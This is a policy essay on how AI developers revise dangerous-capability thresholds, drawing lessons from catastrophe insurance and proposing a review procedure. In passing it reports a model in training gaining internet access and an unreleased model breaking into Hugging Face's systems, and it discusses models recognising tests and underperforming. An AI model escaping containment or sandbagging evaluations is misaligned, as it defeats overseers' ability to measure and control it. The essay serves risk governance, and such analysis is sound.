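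Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These tests measured the ability described in the threshold much more directly than a benchmark score does. The definition still requires success in "many" critical systems, so going from these two examples to the Critical level was a judgement.

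OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and according to its *Safety overview* (2026) it released the model on 3 September. The halt rule describes a confirmed Critical model that has to wait for a safeguard standard, and OpenAI announced no such waiting period. OpenAI was stricter than the rule in pausing work when it could not rule out the Critical level, but looser in continuing smaller-scale work on Astra under tighter controls. Its posts describe Astra's safeguards but don't make clear whether they amount to the general standard that the framework had promised.

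The threshold did not change during these weeks. Astra crossed the one OpenAI had set in April 2025, before the company finished an update it had expected to complete by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

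If a developer has to make a safety case, training stops when the evidence is too weak to argue that the model is safe. Under a capability threshold, it continues unless tests suggest that the model has become too dangerous. Requiring a safety case could therefore make the system stricter without changing the risk tolerance, provided that the argument has to meet a fixed standard. OpenAI has described what a safety case should cover but has not set a maximum probability of severe harm for it.

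In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause activity after a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Monitors noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, use by employees and public release, and a model now needs a safety review before it moves from one to the next.

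### Google DeepMind's lower levels

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies were considering similar models and much the same research, so they probably made different choices because they defined severe harm differently, and that definition is part of the tolerance.

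OpenAI dropped its medium level in 2025, while Google DeepMind's 2026 framework added tracked levels below the critical ones. A tracked level is a better operational threshold if it gives the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. Adding one leaves the critical level and the tolerance unchanged. It may not give the company enough time if the two levels are close together, because one large improvement could take a model past both between tests.

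In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached critical levels. Lower levels can show that a model is approaching a critical level, but determining whether it has reached that level still requires a test that can distinguish a model that is close from one that is there.

### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

By late 2026, all three developers had reported that they could not confidently rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI had responded with precautions on at least four occasions. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes the December 2025 decision, and the companies' own accounts describe the other decisions.

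| Date | Threshold in doubt | Precaution | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Activated ASL-3 safeguards | Still ambiguous in February 2026 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: High level | Planned as though new models could reach it | Treated a released model as High for cyberattacks from February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: lower AI research level | Published a sabotage risk report | Version 3.0 changed the definition two weeks later |
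| August 2026 | OpenAI: Critical level for cyberattacks | Paused work that lacked stricter controls | Confirmed 25 days later |

A developer can be right to add safeguards early, even to a model that is probably harmless, for the same reason that an insurer can be right to plan above its central estimate. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability does nine times as much harm as adding safeguards a model didn't need, and let p be the probability that the model has the ability. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when 9 × p > 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the cut-off falls to 1%.

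When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, readers can't tell how likely the danger is, because the phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 40%. The finding also tends to become permanent. Once models score high on all the quick tests, those tests can't show that the next, more capable model is safe either. The developer then applies the safeguards to every new model, and the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing its estimated probability and naming the evidence that would lower it.

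### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that some precautions came early. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial fits a threat model in which novices mainly lack laboratory skill rather than written guidance. If that model is right, developers should rely less on scores on written tests as an operational threshold. The result also suggests that mid-2025 models might not have reached Anthropic's capability threshold when the company activated ASL-3. It is not a reason to raise that threshold, which already refers to significant help rather than test scores.

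A trial can fail to find a statistically significant effect even when the effect is real. Suppose half the participants had AI help and 5% of those without it completed the tasks. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit only if AI help raised the success rate to about 20%. It would probably miss an increase from 5% to 10%, even though that doubling would matter if many people had access to the model.

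The trial also doesn't show what later models can do. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year after the models the novices used, and a newer model might be better at spotting why an experiment failed, which is the kind of help a beginner in a laboratory needs. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who matter more for thresholds about novel weapons. Its results somewhat lower the estimated danger from mid-2025 models, but they deserve less weight for the models of late 2026 because the hazard has changed since the trial.

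### Lag and overcorrection

The evidence of lag is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI knew in April 2025 that it had no safeguard standard for Critical models and expected to update its framework before it needed one. Nearly 16 months later, it had not yet done so and could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The lack of monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems is more serious because underestimating that model had consequences outside the company. Anthropic was similarly slow. It left ASL-4 largely undefined in 2023 and still had not filled that gap when it restructured its policy in 2026.

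Overcorrection is more plausible for biological weapons. Anthropic adopted safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models of the time seemed to give novices little practical help. But Anthropic reported that it could meet the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. If so, acting one model generation too early was a smaller mistake than acting one generation too late would have been.

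The burden on users is harder to see. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including cyberdefense. A break-in leads to an investigation and news reports, but a researcher may simply give up when the system refuses a harmless question, so the public record probably understates overcorrection. Developers could partly correct this by publishing how often their safeguards block legitimate requests.

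Developers can also add strict safeguards while weakening their commitments. Anthropic responded to uncertainty about individual models by adding protections to them, but it also lengthened its testing interval, narrowed its security standard and replaced firm promises with goals. It based none of these three policy changes on published evidence that the danger had fallen. The changes determine how much freedom the company will have with its next model.

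After 2006, reinsurance underwriters adopted higher hurricane estimates quickly and lower ones slowly. AI developers could similarly add precautionary safeguards quickly and remove them slowly. OpenAI has promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but neither its announcements about Astra nor Anthropic's account of the 2026 rewrite specifies a test result that would lead the company to withdraw a safeguard.

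## What carries over from catastrophe insurance to AI

Insurers have been revising limits based on catastrophe models since Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and AI developers have been revising capability thresholds only since 2023. The argument for learning from insurers has four premises:

1. An insurer's limit depends on an estimate of the hazard, so it can become wrong when the estimate changes.
2. A capability threshold depends on a hazard estimate in the same way.
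3. Insurers' experience shows which ways of revising a limit work and which don't.
4. The conditions that made those ways work for insurers also exist in AI.

The 2011 hurricane revision is enough to show that limits depend on estimates. Capability thresholds depend on threat models in a similar way. Insurers' experience is better evidence of mistakes than of remedies. For example, it shows that underwriters adopted increases faster than reductions, but it includes no comparison between insurers that fixed their timetable in advance and those that didn't.

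The claim that AI shares insurance's conditions is the weakest of the four.

### How the conditions differ

Hurricane modellers have more than a century of landfalls and detailed claims from recent storms. AI risk modellers have much less loss data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that incident records often don't show what an AI system contributed, and that damage estimates for the same kind of event vary widely between sources. These problems make it hard to test an AI risk model against past losses, the way insurers test hurricane models against old storms. As criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will also find fewer attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

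A developer that releases an AI model adds to the hazard it is estimating, whereas an insurer that covers a house in Miami doesn't make a hurricane more likely. The developer therefore has more control over the hazard, since it can delay a release. It also has a weaker reason to be careful, because most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people, while an insurer pays claims from its own capital.

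Attackers who meet a good defence look for a way around it, whereas hurricanes don't respond to stronger roofs, so evidence about attacks goes out of date faster than evidence about wind damage. Participants in the workshop were also concerned that AI models might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Defenders adapt too. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that frontier models strengthen both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers.

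An insurer's capital limits the damage from a bad estimate, and reinsurers and guaranty funds provide further protection. No comparable fund exists for AI. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes financial damage starting at hundreds of billions of dollars. Singh (2024) reports that three vendors' models estimate the 1-in-200 global loss for cyber insurance at $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. Insured losses are only part of economic damage, but even the highest estimate is about a sixth of $200 billion.

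Insurers can also correct a mistake when policies come up for renewal. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it at any time, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies. Suppose an underestimate leads to $100 million of extra expected harm in the first year. An insurer that reprices after a year stops there. If the harm from released weights falls by 20% a year as defences improve, the total is:

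$100 million × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = $500 million

That changes how cautious a developer should be. In the earlier nine-to-one example, if a missed danger became five times as harmful, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger reached about 2%, rather than 10%.

Finally, insurers usually buy their models from vendors that don't sell the insurance, and they can compare models from several vendors. AI developers write their own threat models and hold most of the data. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds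 of evidence were missing, but readers could not check how the evidence led to those conclusions.

### How fast AI capabilities change

Hurricanes change little in the two years or so between versions of a US hurricane model, so revisions mostly reflect better knowledge of the same hazard. In AI, the hazard itself can change substantially between estimates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. Over the two years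 between hurricane model versions, task length would grow 8-fold if it doubled every 8 months and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models.

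AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

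After the success rate reaches 100%, further progress can still show up in time and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, about 60% less on both measures.

These tests measure whether a model can break into a particular network under particular conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but they don't show how often a criminal would get the same help from the public version or succeed against a company that monitors its network.

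Pretraining loss is another measure of the pace. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI released its loss figures in November 2026 in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of OpenAI's models for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after February (0.12) than in the four years before (0.09).

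The break in the trend may be a weaker guide to future progress than it appears. The LessWrong commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration was catching up and won't continue at the same speed. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little of it. Two broader measures of capability don't show the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for the difference is that models vary in how much they benefit from producing longer output.

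Pretraining loss can also miss progress, because it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This matters because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports shared measures but lists drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and such a limit would bind the company, but the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports the point independently.

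None of these is a measure of harm, because the same test score is compatible with very different amounts of damage. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, 1% of the attacks succeed and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. A new AI model that doubles the success rate raises this to $400 million. If defenders use the same model to fix enough flaws to halve the success rate, the damage returns to $200 million. But if the model also makes attacks so easy that another 4,000 people take them up, the damage reaches $1 billion even with those fixes.

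Epoch AI, a research group, reported in June 2026 that sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, but its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast of harm, but a short period without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. Even if the launch had raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 10%, there would still have been a 98% chance of none in the first two months.

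### Cyber insurance as a middle case

Cyber insurers face adversaries and fast technical change, but they still have premiums, claims and capital. Their catastrophe models simulate events that hit many customers at once, such as a ransomware attack or an outage at a large cloud provider.

Cyber loss models differ far more than hurricane models do. Guy Carpenter compared models from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS in 2023, and the highest 1-in-200 loss was just over twice the lowest. The highest 1-in-50 loss was about five times the lowest, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023). The four models of Florida hurricane losses compared earlier differed by 31% at the 1-in-100 level. Some of the difference between cyber models comes from what each vendor counts. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event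 at Up to $33.4B* explains that CyberCube's ransomware scenario hit more companies and its data theft scenario included financial fraud.

Guy Carpenter said in 2023 that the models were "gradually converging" (Carrier Management, 2023). All three vendors then released their annual updates, and the broker reran the same sample of 50,000 insured risks. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) found that the modelled losses were "not necessarily converging". Guidewire had removed some of the most severe events because it doubted they were plausible, which considerably lowered its modelled extreme losses. CyberCube's rose significantly because its largest scenarios now affected more companies.

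Two vendors that had watched the same attacks for a year revised their estimates in opposite directions, which suggests that judgement mattered at least as much as new data. Guidewire also cut its estimates for smaller businesses, citing research and "market feedback". Feedback from insurers can correct real errors, but insurers also benefit from lower estimates. More data did help with ransomware, where frequent attacks brought the vendors' views closer together, but the vendors have no such experience of the extreme events that determine an insurer's limit.

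When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, CyberCube responded without waiting for its next model version. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* examined how far an insurer's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) could exceed plan before the insurer could next reprice. CyberCube's existing model gave a 25% chance that the ratio would come in 10 points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points and a low single-digit chance of 30 points. CyberCube said Mythos was a good reason to review those assumptions. It also pointed clients to a setting in version 6 of its model that simulates more frequent attacks.

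Claims as a share of premiums have already risen by 30 percentage points once. For an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and expects $60 million in claims, such a rise means $90 million in claims, before expenses. Ransomware spread rapidly in 2019, but according to CyberCube, insurers as a group acknowledged the losses only when the annual accounts came out in early 2020. During a one-year delay, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about sixfold at the rate AISI estimated in February.

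CyberCube sells the model it recommends, and worried insurers are more likely to buy it. In a 2026 publication, it also urged modellers to start including AI, especially the risk that many companies depend on the same AI, cloud or computing provider. The magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, which lacks that commercial interest, took a similar view in mid-2026, suggesting that actuaries reconsider how often attacks occur, including in catastrophe models. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a white paper by the insurer AXIS, the broker Gallagher, the modeller Moody's and the reinsurer Munich Re, describes a whole class of attack as the "missing link" of these models. All four companies make money from cyber risk, but Moody's had little to gain by advertising a gap in its own product.

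Some insurers limited their exposure without waiting for a better estimate. In Insurance Business' *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*, a broker cited media reports of insurers capping losses. A cap limits what the insurer pays for each event, so it works even if the estimated frequency is wrong.

Public authorities mostly gave advice. The BIS bulletin, which represents only its authors' views, called for organisations to adopt frontier models quickly to find and fix flaws in their code. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. CyberCube also mentions urgent meetings at the US Treasury and the Bank of England. None of these steps changed how much capital insurers must hold.

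Cyber insurers can manage a limit even when their models' estimates differ fivefold and change every year. But they rely on caps, capital and annual renewals, and AI developers have only partial substitutes for these.

### Revising a threshold without frequencies

The best reason to reject the analogy is that AI developers have neither a frequency for each event nor a common unit for every loss. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment, developed for nuclear power and aerospace, assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is poor for AI systems that people can use for almost anything. Without frequencies, much of what insurers have learned seems unusable.

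AI also lacks an agreed measure of loss. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is hundreds of times higher. Two developers could both report that they had kept their tolerance fixed while measuring it against very different losses. Borrowing insurers' formulas could make this worse by making guesses look precise. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current models treat the parameters as independent.

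A lack of frequencies did not cause insurers' worst mistakes in revising limits. The underwriters who acted on increases immediately and put off reductions had plenty of numbers, and so did the bond sponsors who chose another vendor after RMS raised its estimates. A rule against choosing a model for its answer works just as well when the answer is a test score or a written judgement. Insurers' frequencies are also less reliable than they look, because large losses are too rare to confirm them. Kim Roberts of Guy Carpenter made the same point about property models, warning Snape in *Cat models face their next test as insurers rethink risk* that the future might not resemble the past they rely on.

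Building a risk model can help before anyone has reliable numbers to put in it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the work exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps that most limit an attacker. They also describe a method that some of them helped develop. Experts estimate how benchmark results affect the number of attackers, their success rates and the damage, which gives a range for expected annual damage. These estimates will become outdated when models' abilities exceed what the benchmarks can measure.

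The reply is convincing for rules about who decides, when they decide and what they must disclose, but much less so for rules about the size of a change, because nothing in AI yet corresponds to a 31% cut in exposure. A developer can still keep its tolerance constant in words by naming a fixed point of comparison, as OpenAI does when it compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Outsiders can then ask whether a revision allows more help than before, even if nobody can say how many attacks would follow.

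### Which lessons hold

| Lesson from insurance | Holds for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State whether the hazard estimate, the test or the tolerance has changed | Yes | The distinction needs no frequencies |
| Judge each part of a revision on its own evidence | Yes | Results for cyberattacks say little about biological weapons |
| Fix the timetable before seeing the result | Yes | Developers also gain from some answers more than others |
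| Measure small changes from the last full review | Yes | Many small gains in ability can add up to a large one |
| Give new evidence more weight when the hazard moves fast | In altered form | The direction is right, but developers lack the data to calculate the weight |
| Plan for more than the central estimate | In altered form | Released weights call for a larger margin because nobody can recall them |
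| Compare models from independent vendors | In altered form | Outside testers have to take the vendors' place, and they depend on developers for access |
| Rely on capital to absorb a mistake | No | The worst harms exceed any fund and fall on other people |
| Wait for losses to show which estimate was right | No | The AI model will be obsolete, or the harm done, before the evidence arrives |

Gradual transitions are the hardest lesson to apply to AI. An insurer that cuts its exposure in two steps takes only a little extra risk, because the hurricane hazard barely changes between the steps. If AI abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow 2.4-fold during a six-month transition, and safeguards designed for the model at the start may be too weak by the end. A developer can therefore phase in safeguards safely only if it holds back more capable models during the transition.

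## A procedure for revising AI thresholds between model generations

The procedure below combines the lessons that carry over from insurance with proposals from AI risk researchers. Before training its next model, a developer would record its assumptions, choose what triggers a review and set an early-warning level. It would take the remaining steps once new evidence put a threshold in doubt.

### Step 1: Record the tolerance, the threat model and the assumptions

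When a threshold turns out to be wrong, a developer can find the faulty step only if it recorded how it set the threshold. The record starts with the risk tolerance, which most developers leave vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and none reached 25% on defining a tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may have clearer internal limits, but outsiders can't hold them to those.

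A developer can state its risk tolerance as a number, such as a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, or as a fixed comparison, such as no meaningful help to attackers beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them. The number limits total harm, but nobody can yet estimate the chance reliably. The comparison is easier to test but doesn't account for how many people use the model. In either case, the developer should write the tolerance down before it sees the next model's results, because otherwise it can fit the tolerance to the model it has already built.

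The threat model should show how the stages of an attack combine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages and multiplies their chances of success, because an attacker has to complete them all. If one stage works only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds at most 1% of the time, even with perfect help with planning. That limit holds only if attackers have just one way through the difficult stage and AI can't help with it. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, a stage succeeds 27% of the time. Laboratory automation could also let AI help overcome practical obstacles.

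Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking every such assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that staff can see which ones new information has undermined. For a biological threshold, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill | Trial with 153 novices and mid-2025 models | Medium for those models, low for newer ones | A trial in which a newer model clearly raises success rates |
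| Every route to the materials is difficult | Expert judgement | Low | An easier or automated route |
| The test measures the model's full ability | Several ways of prompting give similar scores | Medium | Signs that the model recognises the test |
| Outsiders can't copy the model's weights | Security review | Medium | A break-in or a new method of attack |

A register can become so long that nobody reads it. To find the entries that matter, the developer can vary each assumption across its plausible range and see how much the risk estimate changes. The register also has to include judgements that seem too obvious to write down, such as OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had entered that judgement in a register, someone would have had to give evidence for it.

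Jackson and colleagues compare two methods of turning assumptions into a risk estimate, and people who developed each method contributed to the comparison. In the scenario method, experts follow representative attacks from start to finish, first without AI and then with it, and turn benchmark results into a range for expected annual damage. The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors such as an attacker's skill or the strength of a defence, in which each factor changes the probabilities of those that depend on it. The network gives the probability that a threat exceeds a chosen risk limit.

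Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is often good at the others. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to have a 90% chance of success at each of an attack's two stages or a 10% chance at each. The average is 50% per stage, and multiplying the averages gives 25% for the whole attack, but the correct figure is 41%. A network can represent this connection, though it requires many more estimates. A factor with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

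The scenario method is easier to revise, because a failed assumption usually belongs to one stage of one attack. A network is better when several abilities and defences interact and experts know enough to supply the probabilities. Both methods miss attacks that nobody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. Setting a threshold requires an upper bound. If the modelled attacks account for only half the risk, a modelled total just under the tolerance means the true risk is almost twice the tolerance.

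### Step 2: Choose what triggers a review

AI models improve at irregular intervals, so an annual review may come months too late or find nothing new. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that new evidence should trigger updates. Jackson and colleagues warn that a purely calendar-based cycle leaves estimates out of date when the hazard changes quickly and wastes work when it doesn't. A developer could use five triggers:

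- A much more capable model appears. The developer needs a number for this, such as a doubling since the last full review in the length of tasks a model can complete. Competitors' models count too, because they change what attackers can already do.
- Investigators document a new kind of attack.
- An evaluation gives a surprising result. To know what is surprising, the developer has to write down the range it expects before running the test. A score below the range also needs explaining, since the test may have failed.
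- Evidence undermines an important assumption in the register.
- A fixed date arrives. This is a backstop in case staff missed the other triggers.

Triggers fail if nobody watches for them. The relevant evidence is scattered across incident reports, threat intelligence and records of how people use the model, so the developer has to give someone access to all of it and the authority to start a review. If triggers are so sensitive that staff review the threshold every week, they will soon do it carelessly. Staff can use a short initial check to decide whether an event deserves a full review.

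Even good triggers don't cover a hazard that has no threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same cyber range, but the result triggered nothing under Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold.

### Step 3: Set an early-warning level

Models keep improving while a developer confirms a warning and prepares safeguards. The warning therefore has to come early enough that models are still below the limit when the safeguards are ready. If ability doubles every d months, and testing and response take t months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in that time. This factor is the margin:

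warning level = limit / 2^(t/d)

Suppose the limit is the ability to complete cyber tasks that take a person 80 hours, and testing and response take six months. The table gives the warning level for several doubling times, including AISI's estimates of 8 months (November 2025) and 4.7 months (February 2026).

| Doubling time (d) | Margin | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 | 48-hour tasks |
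| 4.7 months | 2.4 | 33-hour tasks |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 28-hour tasks |
| 2 months | 8 | 10-hour tasks |

The margin depends only on the ratio of t to d, so a developer can make up for faster progress by responding faster. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, cutting t from six months to three keeps the warning level at 28 hours. The gap between tests is part of t, because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test. If tests are six months apart and responding takes three months, t is nine months, and a four-month doubling time puts the warning level at 17 hours.

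Nobody knows the doubling time precisely. A developer might consider two, four and eight months equally likely. Planning for the average, about 4.7 months, gives a margin of 2.4, which is too small in two of the three cases. Planning for two months gives a large enough margin in all three, but if the true figure is eight, the warning comes 18 months earlier than necessary. The developer should still lean towards the shorter time, because a late warning can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which is worse than the extra testing and preparation that an early one requires.

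The formula also assumes smooth progress, but abilities can jump from one model to the next. If one model completes 20-hour tasks and its successor completes 100-hour tasks, the developer breaches the limit without any warning. AISI's Zero Energy results showed such a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For some model to fall between the warning and the limit, the margin has to be at least as large as the biggest jump the developer expects. A possible fivefold jump puts the warning at 16 hours, even if the doubling time alone would allow 28. The developer then has to hold back the next model until the safeguards are ready. Testing a model at intervals during training could also reveal a jump while it is happening.

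A test needs tasks well beyond the limit. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR's measure of how long a task models can handle was close to saturation by May 2026, because few of its tasks were still too hard for frontier models. If a model gets a perfect score on a test whose longest task takes 40 hours, then until the developer has a harder test, it should assume that the model may already be over the 80-hour limit.

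A model that recognises a test can score below its ability and so appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write biological protocols, and had set a twofold improvement in scores as its limit. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, but that Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and underperformed. Before relaxing a threshold because of a lower score, a developer should check for this by comparing results on obvious and disguised tests.

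### Step 4: Choose an interim rule

After a trigger, a developer must decide what to do with a model before knowing whether the threshold is right. The developer can pause work on the model, restrict who may use it, or release it with added safeguards. The best choice depends on the probability p that the model is too dangerous.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without new safeguards would cause $20 billion of harm during a two-month review. Added safeguards would prevent 60% of that harm, and restricted access 95%. Restricting access costs $0.2 billion in lost benefits, and a pause costs $0.5 billion but prevents all the harm. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

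| Interim rule | Formula | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | 8 × p | 0.08 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Restricted access | 0.2 + p | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Added safeguards are cheapest when p is below about 3%, restricted access between 3% and 30%, and a pause above 30%. The amounts are invented, but a developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability hasn't yet justified its choice, because p could be in any of these ranges.

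Anterola and colleagues estimate how the harm from cyberattacks depends on who can use a model. For the most advanced models of June 2026, they estimate that public access adds well over $1 billion a year in harm, and that only internal company use is clearly below that level. Access for vetted customers might also be safe enough if independent audits confirmed that the checks worked. The researchers used their own illustrative figures for each kind of access, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

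Restricting outside access doesn't help if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, was unreleased. The interim rule for such a hazard has to cover training and testing as well as release.

An interim rule can also end for the wrong reason, such as a competitor's release. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. A developer should settle in advance who can impose the rule, what evidence would end it and when that evidence is due. If the date passes without the evidence, the restrictions should stay in place, because otherwise the developer could wait out the deadline and release the model without finishing the tests.

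### Step 5: Decide the new threshold

The review ends with a decision to keep, tighten or loosen the threshold. The developer should say whether it has changed the hazard estimate, the test or the tolerance, and then decide how much evidence the change requires.

There are good reasons to demand more evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening it. A threshold that is too lax can do much more harm than one that is too strict, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. Developers also profit from looser limits, so they may too easily accept evidence that the risk is low. Much of that evidence is weak, since a low test score or a few months without incidents can have many other causes.

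The main objection to a threshold that can only be tightened is that it would get stricter even when the danger stayed the same. Suppose a developer's estimates of the danger have independent lognormal errors with a sigma of 0.3, and it tightens its threshold after every new high but never loosens it. After five estimates, it will typically be acting as if the danger were about 42% greater than it is. The excess strictness restricts legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems. It can also erode support for the threshold inside the company until managers replace the whole policy, and the useful limits could be lost along with the excessive ones.

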